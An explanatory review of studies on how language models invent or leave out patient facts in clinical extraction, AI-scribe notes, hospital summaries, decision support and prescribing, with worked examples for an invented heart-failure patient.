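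With two-step questions, if the model wrongly answers "no" to the first question, it does not look for evidence. A "no" to the yes-or-no question that Ahsan and colleagues used could also mean either that the patient does not have the condition or that the notes do not mention it. For allergies, it would be better to ask first whether the record contains any statement about them, and then what the statement is. The first answer would be "yes" for a record containing "No known allergies" and "no" for a record with no statement about allergies. Ahsan and colleagues did not test this wording.

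A warning that the text may be inaccurate greatly reduced GPT-5's errors, but all 300 cases in the original experiment contained a fabricated detail, so a model that treated every detail as doubtful would have scored well. Researchers would have to give the same warning with accurate cases to measure how often the model rejects real findings.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured wrongful abstention and found that precision was generally high, meaning that models were usually right when they abstained. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) also made the models abstain more often when they should. This suggests that models of that period could have abstained considerably more before wrongly withheld answers became a serious problem. But the benchmark covers many subjects, and the balance may differ for clinical notes.

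A confidence threshold can withhold true statements as well as invented ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements about patients, of which 50 are invented, and a threshold withholds 80% of the invented statements (40) and 10% of the true ones (95). These numbers are hypothetical, but a score that performed this well could have an AUC above 0.9.

| | True | Invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
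| Shown | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Withheld | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The share of invented statements among those shown falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but 95 of the 135 withheld statements (70%) are true. Because inventions are fairly rare, even a good filter removes more true statements than false ones. A system could reduce this loss by showing doubtful statements with a label and checking them against the record.

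A threshold also works only if the score reflects the record. "No known allergies" is a stock phrase in clinical notes, so a model might give it a high probability even when the record has no entry. Matheson and colleagues suggest measuring confidence differently, by asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary in meaning. This would catch a model that answered "penicillin", "latex" and "none" on three attempts, but not one that answered "no known allergies" every time.

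The right threshold depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. The penalty, t/(1 − t), is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels, which is nine at a threshold of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real-world harm in general tests, because the harm differs between uses. A hospital designing a form for one purpose has a narrower problem. It could set a high threshold for allergies, where a wrong "no" can cause a severe reaction and an abstention may only mean that someone has to ask the patient. A lower threshold could be reasonable for a registry question, where an abstractor may have to go back through dozens of documents after an abstention.

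## Drafting notes and summaries

A clinical note is a single document, unlike a registry form, where a model can decline one question and still answer the next. Readers expect a SOAP note to contain a history, examination findings, a diagnosis and a plan, and most of the notes in a model's training text probably had all four. A model is therefore more likely to follow the heading "Physical examination" with a list of findings than to leave it blank. If the source text contains no findings, the model can still infer plausible ones from the patient's complaints and general medical knowledge.

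The model also has to make more decisions when it writes a longer document. An extraction form can require a quotation with each entry, but a note condenses a conversation into clinical language, and for each phrase the model has to decide who made the observation and how certain it was.

Suppose the invented patient phones the clinic a week after the visit. Here are two possible drafts of the note:

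| Part of the note | What came up on the call | Draft that fills the gaps | Draft that keeps to the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Breathing is easier, ankles look less swollen | Breathing easier. | Breathing easier. Ankles less swollen, according to the patient. |
| Objective | Nothing | Mild swelling of both ankles. Lungs clear. | No examination (telephone call). |
| Allergies | Nothing | No known allergies. | Not discussed. |
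| Plan | Carvedilol is an option if the blood tests are normal | Started carvedilol. | Consider carvedilol if blood tests are normal. |

The first draft contains errors, even though it reads like a more thorough note. It presents the patient's remark about swollen ankles as the doctor's observation, and nothing in the call supports "lungs clear" or "no known allergies". It also says "started carvedilol" when the drug was only an option. If the doctor signs this draft, a model that later reads the record may list carvedilol as a current drug, and a check against the record would support it.

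Studies of real drafts have found many invented details in the plan. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested two older models on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, while omissions mostly concerned the examination and the history of the complaint, possibly because a diagnosis makes the usual treatment easy to predict but reveals much less about what the patient said or the doctor found. Most errors were unlikely to do much harm. The average harm score was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

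### What three commercial scribes got wrong

An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which a clinician is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. Scribes B and C listened to audio. None of the three had access to a patient record.

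Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings affected 177 notes, or 31.3%, though this share depends heavily on how strict the reviewing models are.

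Several findings can describe the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. The table shows six of the groups the findings fell into.

| Error | Findings | From Scribe A (text input) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
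| Allergies or medications missing or wrong | 111 | 19 | 33 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 10 | 34 | A patient named after a chemotherapy drug |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 0 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific date |
| History written as an examination in a remote consultation | 42 | 0 | 10 | Examination findings after a telephone call |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 4 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book |
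| Option recorded as a prescription or order | 14 | 6 | 4 | A choice of two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |

In one telephone consultation, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Scribe C's note nevertheless has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. The patient may have described the rash accurately, but a later reader would think a clinician had seen it. Fox and colleagues give no rate for this error because they had no reliable list of the other telephone consultations.

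In a similar error, the clinic's vital signs in one note included a temperature that the patient had taken at home, listed as 13.7°C.

Recording a planned test as done can also cause harm, because nobody books a test that the record shows as complete. In the table's example, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note recorded it as done at the clinic that day. Fox and colleagues had each finding graded for severity. Of the 46 findings in which a planned test or an option became a completed action, 44 were graded "critical", meaning the error could plausibly affect treatment or safety. The audit's filters had already removed most minor errors, so this share does not describe scribe errors in general.

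The design of the test partly explains the invented names and dates. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It also described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". In a clinic, a scribe connected to the record system could take the name and sex from the patient's record. The invented dates are more excusable. One patient's pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C wrote that it began on August 9, 2026, apparently because it treated the day the researchers played the recording as the day of the consultation. In live use, those would usually be the same day. But a note also turned "last December" into December 2025, which contradicted the patient's stated age. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still contained at least one error.

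The largest group of errors concerns allergies and medications, and many are omissions. In one consultation, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Other errors replaced one drug with another. Ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, became nifedipine, a drug for high blood pressure. Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, became cetirizine, an oral antihistamine.

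In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy when it should have recorded that the answer was unclear. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so this error could keep a patient from getting urgent treatment.

Scribes also leave expected parts of a note empty when the source text could fill them. Scribe A often omitted the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, which accounted for another 53 findings. In one case, the doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for gastroenteritis but did not name the condition. The other two scribes had no such findings. Because the problem appeared in both of Scribe A's formats, Fox and colleagues attribute it to how the product structures its notes.

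### Filling a gap or mishearing a word

The audit did not test what caused any of these errors. The content of an error and the scribe's input still give some clues.

Scribes seem to have added examinations to the notes of telephone consultations because notes usually have an examination section. It is hard to see how mishearing could have produced them. The same goes for a patient's sex that nobody stated, and for a note that said symptoms affected the patient's sleep when nobody had mentioned sleep. Notes also often record advice about risks. In one case, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice in the present consultation.

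Writing cetirizine for Cetraben looks like a mishearing, since the names sound alike. So does the temperature of 13.7°C, because a model guessing a missing value would be more likely to write a normal temperature. Mishearing and guessing can also combine when speech recognition software detects only part of a word and fills in a likely one, and cetirizine is a more familiar name than Cetraben.

The transcripts mark the passages for "Gemzar" and the aspirin allergy as inaudible, so in each case the scribe may have misheard a faint sound or supplied the words when there was no sound.

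Errors that record a plan as done don't fit neatly into either description. Scribe A worked from text, so it cannot have misheard anything, yet it made 4 of the 32 errors with planned tests and 6 of the 14 with options. In one case, a doctor proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but Scribes A and B both recorded the spica as given. Expectation may contribute, because notes mostly report what clinicians did, but the model may also have failed to connect the correction with the earlier suggestion.

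Researchers could separate these causes by giving one scribe the audio of a consultation and then an accurate transcript of it. Errors that disappeared with the transcript would come from mishearing the audio. The audit's comparison between Scribe A and the others cannot separate the causes, because the products differ in much more than their input. Anyone trying to fix a scribe needs to know the cause, because a better microphone might help it record "Cetraben" correctly but would not stop a model from inventing an examination.

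### Notes written from accurate transcripts

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write notes from transcripts rather than audio, so it could not mishear what was said. The model produced 450 notes from 25 transcripts under 18 setups. The transcripts came from the same collection of British consultations that the audit used. Fifty doctors took part in the review. For each note, two of them checked every sentence against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements.

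Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and false negations about 30%. As in the emergency department study, the plan section had the most fabrications. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

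A rate of 1.47% per sentence is higher than it may sound, because the notes averaged about 29 sentences. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would make the true share lower. The calculation also shows why length matters. At the same rate per sentence, a note of 10 sentences would have a 14% chance of containing a hallucination.

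Three of the setups show how much the instructions can change the result. One prompt told the model to add nothing that was not in the transcript, to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing, and to treat every decision as a matter of life or death. A later prompt dropped that warning and was much more specific. It told the model to leave out sections the transcript had no information for, to mark a problem's status as "unknown" if nobody mentioned it, and to put only signs from a physical examination under examination findings. In a third setup, the model broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list.

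| Setup (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| More specific prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 is too small to rule out chance, and the two prompts differ in too many ways to tell which change helped. The fall in omissions is more convincing. Letting the model leave out a section addresses its tendency to fill in the parts a note is expected to have, and the rule about examination findings addresses the error that later appeared in the audit's telephone consultations.

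The better prompt included an instruction to always document whether drug allergies were present or not. If nobody mentions allergies in the consultation, a model could follow that instruction by writing "no known allergies", even though another line of the prompt called for "[NOT MENTIONED]". A safer instruction would also offer "not discussed" as an entry.

The large increase with the list of facts is surprising, since splitting a task into steps seems careful. The increase may occur because short facts lose their context. If "we could start carvedilol if your tests are normal" becomes "carvedilol" on the list, the model that writes the note has to guess whether the patient already takes the drug. Asgari and colleagues did not test this explanation. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29, which brought this setup's total to 54, a large part of the total for all 18 setups. The overall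 rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad designs, and a finished product could do better or worse.

All seven authors list Tortus AI, a London company, as an affiliation, and Fox and colleagues class the work as affiliated with a scribe vendor. Asgari and colleagues did the review on the company's own software. They conclude that their best setups made fewer major errors than earlier studies found in notes written by humans. Those studies used different reviewers and definitions, so the comparison is weak. The comparisons between setups are more reliable because the transcripts and the review procedure stayed the same.

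### Learning invention from doctors' summaries

Models may add facts partly because of the examples they learn from. A doctor who writes a discharge summary knows things that are not in the notes, such as a conversation at the bedside or a change of dose an hour before the patient left. The summary can therefore contain true statements that do not appear in the notes.

Summaries that contain details missing from the source text cause trouble when developers use them for fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Each example pairs a source text with a doctor's summary, and training makes the doctor's words more probable given that source. If the doctor wrote a dose that the source does not contain, the model has no way to derive it, but training still makes a dose more likely at that point. After enough examples like this, the model tends to write a dose whether or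 not the source gives one.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this with models that are now old in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They took 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. Two senior medical students checked each summary against a source text, the section of the record describing the hospital stay, and marked every statement about the patient that it did not support. They found 286, or almost three per summary, not counting general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed.

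Hegselmann and colleagues note that such additions are usually not mistakes. This makes no difference for training, because the source text doesn't support them either way.

The researchers then made a cleaned version of the 100 summaries by removing or replacing the unsupported statements. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, but prompted it with five original summaries, five cleaned ones, or no examples. Each setup summarized the same 20 new cases.

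| Model and examples | Unsupported facts per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples cut Llama 2's unsupported facts by 40% without making it omit more of the important facts. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries. GPT-4's unsupported facts fell from 14 to 8, a small drop in absolute terms that could be partly chance. Still, GPT-4 did better with no examples than with five uncleaned ones, so including a few human-written summaries in a prompt may make the output worse.

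In one case, the source stated only that the patient was on metformin, a diabetes drug. The Llama 2 version trained on the original summaries wrote that the patient should increase metformin to 1000 mg twice a day, while the version trained on cleaned summaries wrote that the patient should continue their medications as before. Both versions also wrote that the patient should keep taking antibiotics at home, which the source did not support, so cleaning did not remove every invention. The students did not always agree on what to mark, and in the generated summaries both had independently marked only 59% of the final list.

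The same process could affect scribes. Doctors often examine a patient without describing aloud what they find, then write the findings in the note. A scribe trained on transcripts paired with such notes could learn to add examination findings that nobody mentioned in the conversation. This might explain the telephone examinations in the 2026 audit, but the audit has no information on how the companies trained their products.

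### Summary tools inside hospital record systems

Hospitals already use tools within the record system that summarize a patient's stay. In a study from Mount Sinai in New York, posted on medRxiv in August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one of these tools, Epic IP Insights, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool had produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, and that each summary used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

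The researchers built a detector that splits a summary into single claims and looks for unsupported ones. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about 7 claims in a summary of 60. Some of these flags may be wrong. In a test on five summaries with 295 claims, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95%. If it disagreed with physicians equally often in the full set, the hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and nearer 15% if every one were a missed hallucination. Both estimates are uncertain because the test covered only five summaries.

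The 5.8% does not show whether the notes left out contained facts that the doctor needed, so Yesil Science is too quick to treat it as a serious failing. Around half the text of hospital notes is copied from earlier ones, and a good summary could skip a lot of it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool that was also selective. It covered only certain types of note and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for its input and output together.

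The tool was also inconsistent. When it generated a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both versions can still be accurate if one just leaves out a detail that the other includes, but a doctor who reads only one cannot know which details depended on chance. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

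That willingness to rely on a draft matters because a clinician's review is the usual safeguard. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited the AI drafts less than physicians' drafts, but the attending physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. This suggests automation bias, a tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes.

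A pilot of MedAgentBrief, which writes summaries of hospital stays in several steps, had a more favorable outcome. Hughes reports for TechTarget that the researchers concluded such systems may be safe to use in hospitals "with appropriate guardrails". The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the summaries were safer than those doctors write unaided.

### Errors that patients found

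Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people complained of errors in their records. For Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults in April 2026, and Healthwatch separately collected 44 accounts that people chose to send in. Several patients noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. One, who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but described it as a typo. Another patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

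The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives two further examples from Healthwatch's warning. In one, a scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant there was no demyelination. In the other, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, much like the Cetraben error in the audit. According to the article, 27 different scribes are in use in the English health service.

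These accounts show that errors get past review and into records, but accounts from 44 volunteers cannot show how often this happens. The YouGov survey measured opinions, and most people could not have reported an error because nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Of all respondents, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output.

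A case from Australia shows how one false statement can lead to another. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells a report by the broadcaster ABC about a woman who agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. The urologist's letter to her family doctor said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter, and suspected a dictation or transcription error but could not establish the cause. The case is good evidence that a false statement passed the doctor's review, but weaker evidence that a language model invented it.

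Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which AI scribes recommended by the provincial government processed two simulated consultations. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the auditor found incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated content.

Notes written by humans contain errors too. In an earlier survey for Healthwatch, a quarter of adults had noticed mistakes in their records (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. The three-scribe audit had no human-written notes for comparison, but Fox and colleagues cite two studies that did. In one, by a scribe vendor, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In the other, eleven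 AI scribes and eighteen people wrote notes on five standard cases, and thirty raters who did not know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The first study relied on a single yes-or-no question, and the second rated overall quality instead of counting inventions.

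## Giving advice about one patient from a record and a guideline

A doctor who asks for advice, unlike one who asks for a medication list, wants general medical knowledge as well as facts about the patient. A good answer about how to treat the invented patient's heart failure mentions beta-blockers. Information confusion is still possible, for example if the model writes that the patient already takes carvedilol. The model can also recommend a drug without checking whether something about this patient rules it out, which may do harm even if the advice contains no false statement about the patient.

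### A decision-support tool in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied advice that GPT-4o gave during real consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private company. Most of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Staff could press a button to send the model their notes, without identifying details. It returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination, tests and treatment, which they were free to ignore. The prompt did not include the text of Kenyan guidelines.

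Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 encounters. For each one, they compared the clinician's original notes, the model's first response and the final notes. A second physician independently reviewed a tenth of the cases. The reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 responses (3.4%).

| Type of hallucination | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread abbreviation or drug name | 14 | "FGC", short for fair general condition, became "female genital circumcision" |
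| Contradiction of the notes | 8 | "No signs of dehydration", when the notes did not mention hydration |
| Misinterpreted measurement | 8 | Blood oxygen of 95% flagged as abnormal, despite Nairobi's altitude |
| Reviewer gave too little explanation | 20 | |

In the dehydration example, the model turned an undocumented finding into a negative one, just as writing "no known allergies" does when nobody has asked. In a child with diarrhea, this could lead a clinician to skip an examination that determines the treatment. Agweyu and colleagues class the error as a contradiction, but it is better described as an addition because the notes contained nothing on hydration. The oxygen example is an error about medicine, because a threshold that works at sea level does not suit a city at 1,800 meters. The researchers counted both kinds of error as hallucinations, so the 3.4% includes errors about medicine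 as well as invented facts about patients.

The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug (54 responses), followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). Of the 115 recommendations, 67 reached the final documentation, 25 in full and 42 in part. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

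Advice can agree with a guideline and still be wrong for the patient. The reviewers also rated 1,455 of the responses (99%) as fully or mostly consistent with local guidelines. Only 14 were not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses were among those rated consistent.

The reviewers had found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' original notes (37%). With the tool's advice, clinicians also reduced an existing risk in 118 encounters (8.0% of the total), removing it fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but the detailed results give this split.) In another 362 encounters, the tool offered helpful guidance but the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan.

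Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. The comparison may exaggerate their readiness to follow bad advice. The researchers re-examined the 37 major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow such advice by changing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually requires a change of plan. Many of the 37 were also matters of judgment, and a single reviewer had reported 10 of them.

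This study had no comparison group, but two later studies in the same network did. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version that gave advice automatically. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without it. When adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but chance could explain the difference. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as more appropriate with the tool. They also examined 1,000 responses linked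 to the tool's most serious alerts and judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one.

### Too many drugs, or the wrong ones

Early models tended to recommend far too many drugs. In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a now outdated version of GPT-4, from June 2023, recommended about 86 drugs per hospital patient, while doctors had prescribed about 23. It included 82% of the drugs the doctors had prescribed (its recall), but only 23% of its recommendations matched theirs (its precision). Two Llama models recommended almost every available drug, about 150 per patient. A model fine-tuned on real prescriptions recommended about 24 drugs per patient, with a precision of 64%.

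A test of more recent models gave mixed results. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on the hospital records of 584 patients. Each question describes the patient's background and hospital stay up to one moment, and the model must choose which drugs to prescribe. The correct options are the drugs doctors prescribed at that moment. Each wrong option would make sense if one fact about the patient were different. For example, amoxicillin with clavulanate is a standard treatment for one type of pneumonia but wrong for a patient with a penicillin allergy. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate. The table gives results for four of the 16 models, in percent.

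| Model | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right set of drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 48.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76.5 | 84.6 | 46.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.1 | 85.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 68.3 | 21.7 |

GPT-5 more often left out a drug that the doctors had prescribed, while Gemini-3-Flash more often added one that they had not. So recommending too many drugs is no longer typical of every model. Doctors can reasonably disagree about treatment, but the wrong options in this test were unsuitable for a documented reason.

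Some errors involved facts that the prompt stated plainly. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Two smaller Gemini models chose a drug from the patient's allergy list in a total of 137 cases. When Chen and colleagues repeated the list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided the listed drugs in 117 of the 137 (85%). Repeating the list added no medical knowledge, so a lack of such knowledge cannot explain most of these errors. The researchers reran only the failed cases, so it is unclear whether repeating the list would also make a model reject suitable drugs.

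Models can also recommend too much care in general. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that several models recommended self-care at home much less often than clinicians did, though the models differed.

Another older study shows how a guideline can conflict with a patient's history. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 to write drug regimens for seven intensive care cases. Seven pharmacists each reviewed every regimen, giving 49 reviews per model. The pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of the reviews for GPT-4 and 57.1% for Claude 2. The tests took place in 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

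GPT-3.5 recognized that one patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but gave the guidelines too much weight. It recommended the dose of fluid they advise, although the patient had already received fluids. Models also made the opposite error, giving too much weight to the existing drug list. They continued drugs just because the case listed them, such as baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for a patient without muscle spasms.

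### Instructions for going home

Hospital discharge instructions should combine general advice, such as which symptoms need urgent care, with changes that apply only to the patient. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned two copies of the open model Mistral NeMo to write these instructions from discharge summaries, one with a 21-word prompt and the other with a 587-word prompt that described what to include, such as medication changes and warning signs.

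Two physicians rated 40 outputs from each copy. They considered 16 of those from the detailed prompt safe, 22 safe with minor changes and 2 unsafe. They rated 34 of the short prompt's outputs unsafe.

One patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, was recovering from a blockage and already eating normally. The short-prompt copy advised a gradual return to clear liquids and light foods, and told the patient to avoid fat, fiber and spices. This may be reasonable advice for someone earlier in recovery, but not for this patient.

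Errors in the patient-specific part can be more dangerous. Another patient's doctor had replaced atenolol with metoprolol and made several other changes. The short-prompt copy left out all the medication changes, and the detailed-prompt copy mentioned metoprolol but not the instruction to stop atenolol. Both drugs are beta-blockers, so a patient with atenolol left at home might take the two together, which can slow the heart dangerously.

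The detailed-prompt copy for a patient with vertigo also listed Valium, a sedative, as a drug the hospital had started. The doctor's instructions did not mention it. Alqahtani and colleagues classed this as a hallucination, but they compared the output with the doctor's instructions, not with the full record, so the drug may have been in the discharge summary that the model read. They chose these cases to illustrate errors and did not estimate how often each kind occurs.

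### Keeping the record, the guideline and the inference apart

A procedure for giving advice can separate what the record contains from what the guideline recommends. The table shows the procedure's five steps applied to the invented patient, and the state of the evidence for each step.

| Step | For the invented patient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the relevant facts, each with a quotation | "ejection fraction: 30%", "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day" | Tested in extraction, where models often cited the wrong lines |
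| 2. Mark missing facts as undocumented | Allergies, past use of beta-blockers | Tested in question answering, where models often guessed |
| 3. Have a clinician or the patient confirm the facts | "Do you take any other drugs?" | Reasonable but untested |
| 4. Apply the guideline to the confirmed facts | Is a standard drug missing? | Tested with small models |
| 5. Label each sentence as record, guideline or inference | See the next table | Labels untested, quotations from guidelines tested |

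Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested a system that separates the first step from the fourth. A language model reads the record and fills in fixed fields. An ordinary program then follows the guideline's decision rules, and the model writes up the result. On one set of cases, the system using Qwen3-8B reached the correct conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% when the same model applied the guideline itself. A method in which several copies of the model discussed each case was correct 77.2% of the time.

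On a second set, the rules made almost no difference (69.7% compared with 68.8%). In that set, the guideline sometimes allowed several options, and the model still had to choose among them. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may gain less from fixed rules.

The rules also depend on the extracted facts. In English records of lung cancer patients, the system with Qwen3-8B worked out the exact stage of the cancer 31.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model with a plain prompt. A program that follows the guideline perfectly can still recommend the wrong treatment if it starts from the wrong stage. The rules need a separate branch for missing facts, too. If the program treats a blank allergy field as "no allergies", it will make the same mistake for every patient with a blank.

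The third step, confirmation, can answer questions that no model can answer from the record, such as whether the invented patient still takes apixaban. It works only if people check the facts, and automation bias could lead doctors to approve a neat list without reading it closely. A short list that puts the undocumented items first may help, though this too is untested. The allergy experiment in *RxEval* suggests placing the confirmed facts at the end of the prompt, close to where the answer begins.

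The nearest evidence on the fifth step concerns quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with an exact quotation that supported it. Most models gave exact quotations for more than 90% of their claims, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, from GPT-5-mini.

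Most of the claims that lacked full support were not invented. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A sentence labeled "guideline" may therefore contain a detail that the quoted passage does not cover. Sentences that make only one claim should be easier to label correctly.

### Advice for the invented patient

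The example below applies these labels to the advice on beta-blockers. It uses the leaflet instead of a guideline because the invented file contains no other source on treatment.

| Sentence | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The ejection fraction is 30%. | Record | Clinic note |
| Not taking a beta-blocker according to this record. | Record | Medication list, which has only lisinopril and furosemide |
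| Allergies and past reactions to beta-blockers are not documented. | Record | No entry |
| Standard drugs for this condition include carvedilol, a beta-blocker. | Guideline | Leaflet |
| Consider a beta-blocker. | Inference | The four sentences above |

The words "according to this record" are necessary because another clinic may have prescribed a beta-blocker that the medication list does not show. The word "consider" allows for reasons against the drug that nobody has documented, such as severe asthma or a past bad reaction.

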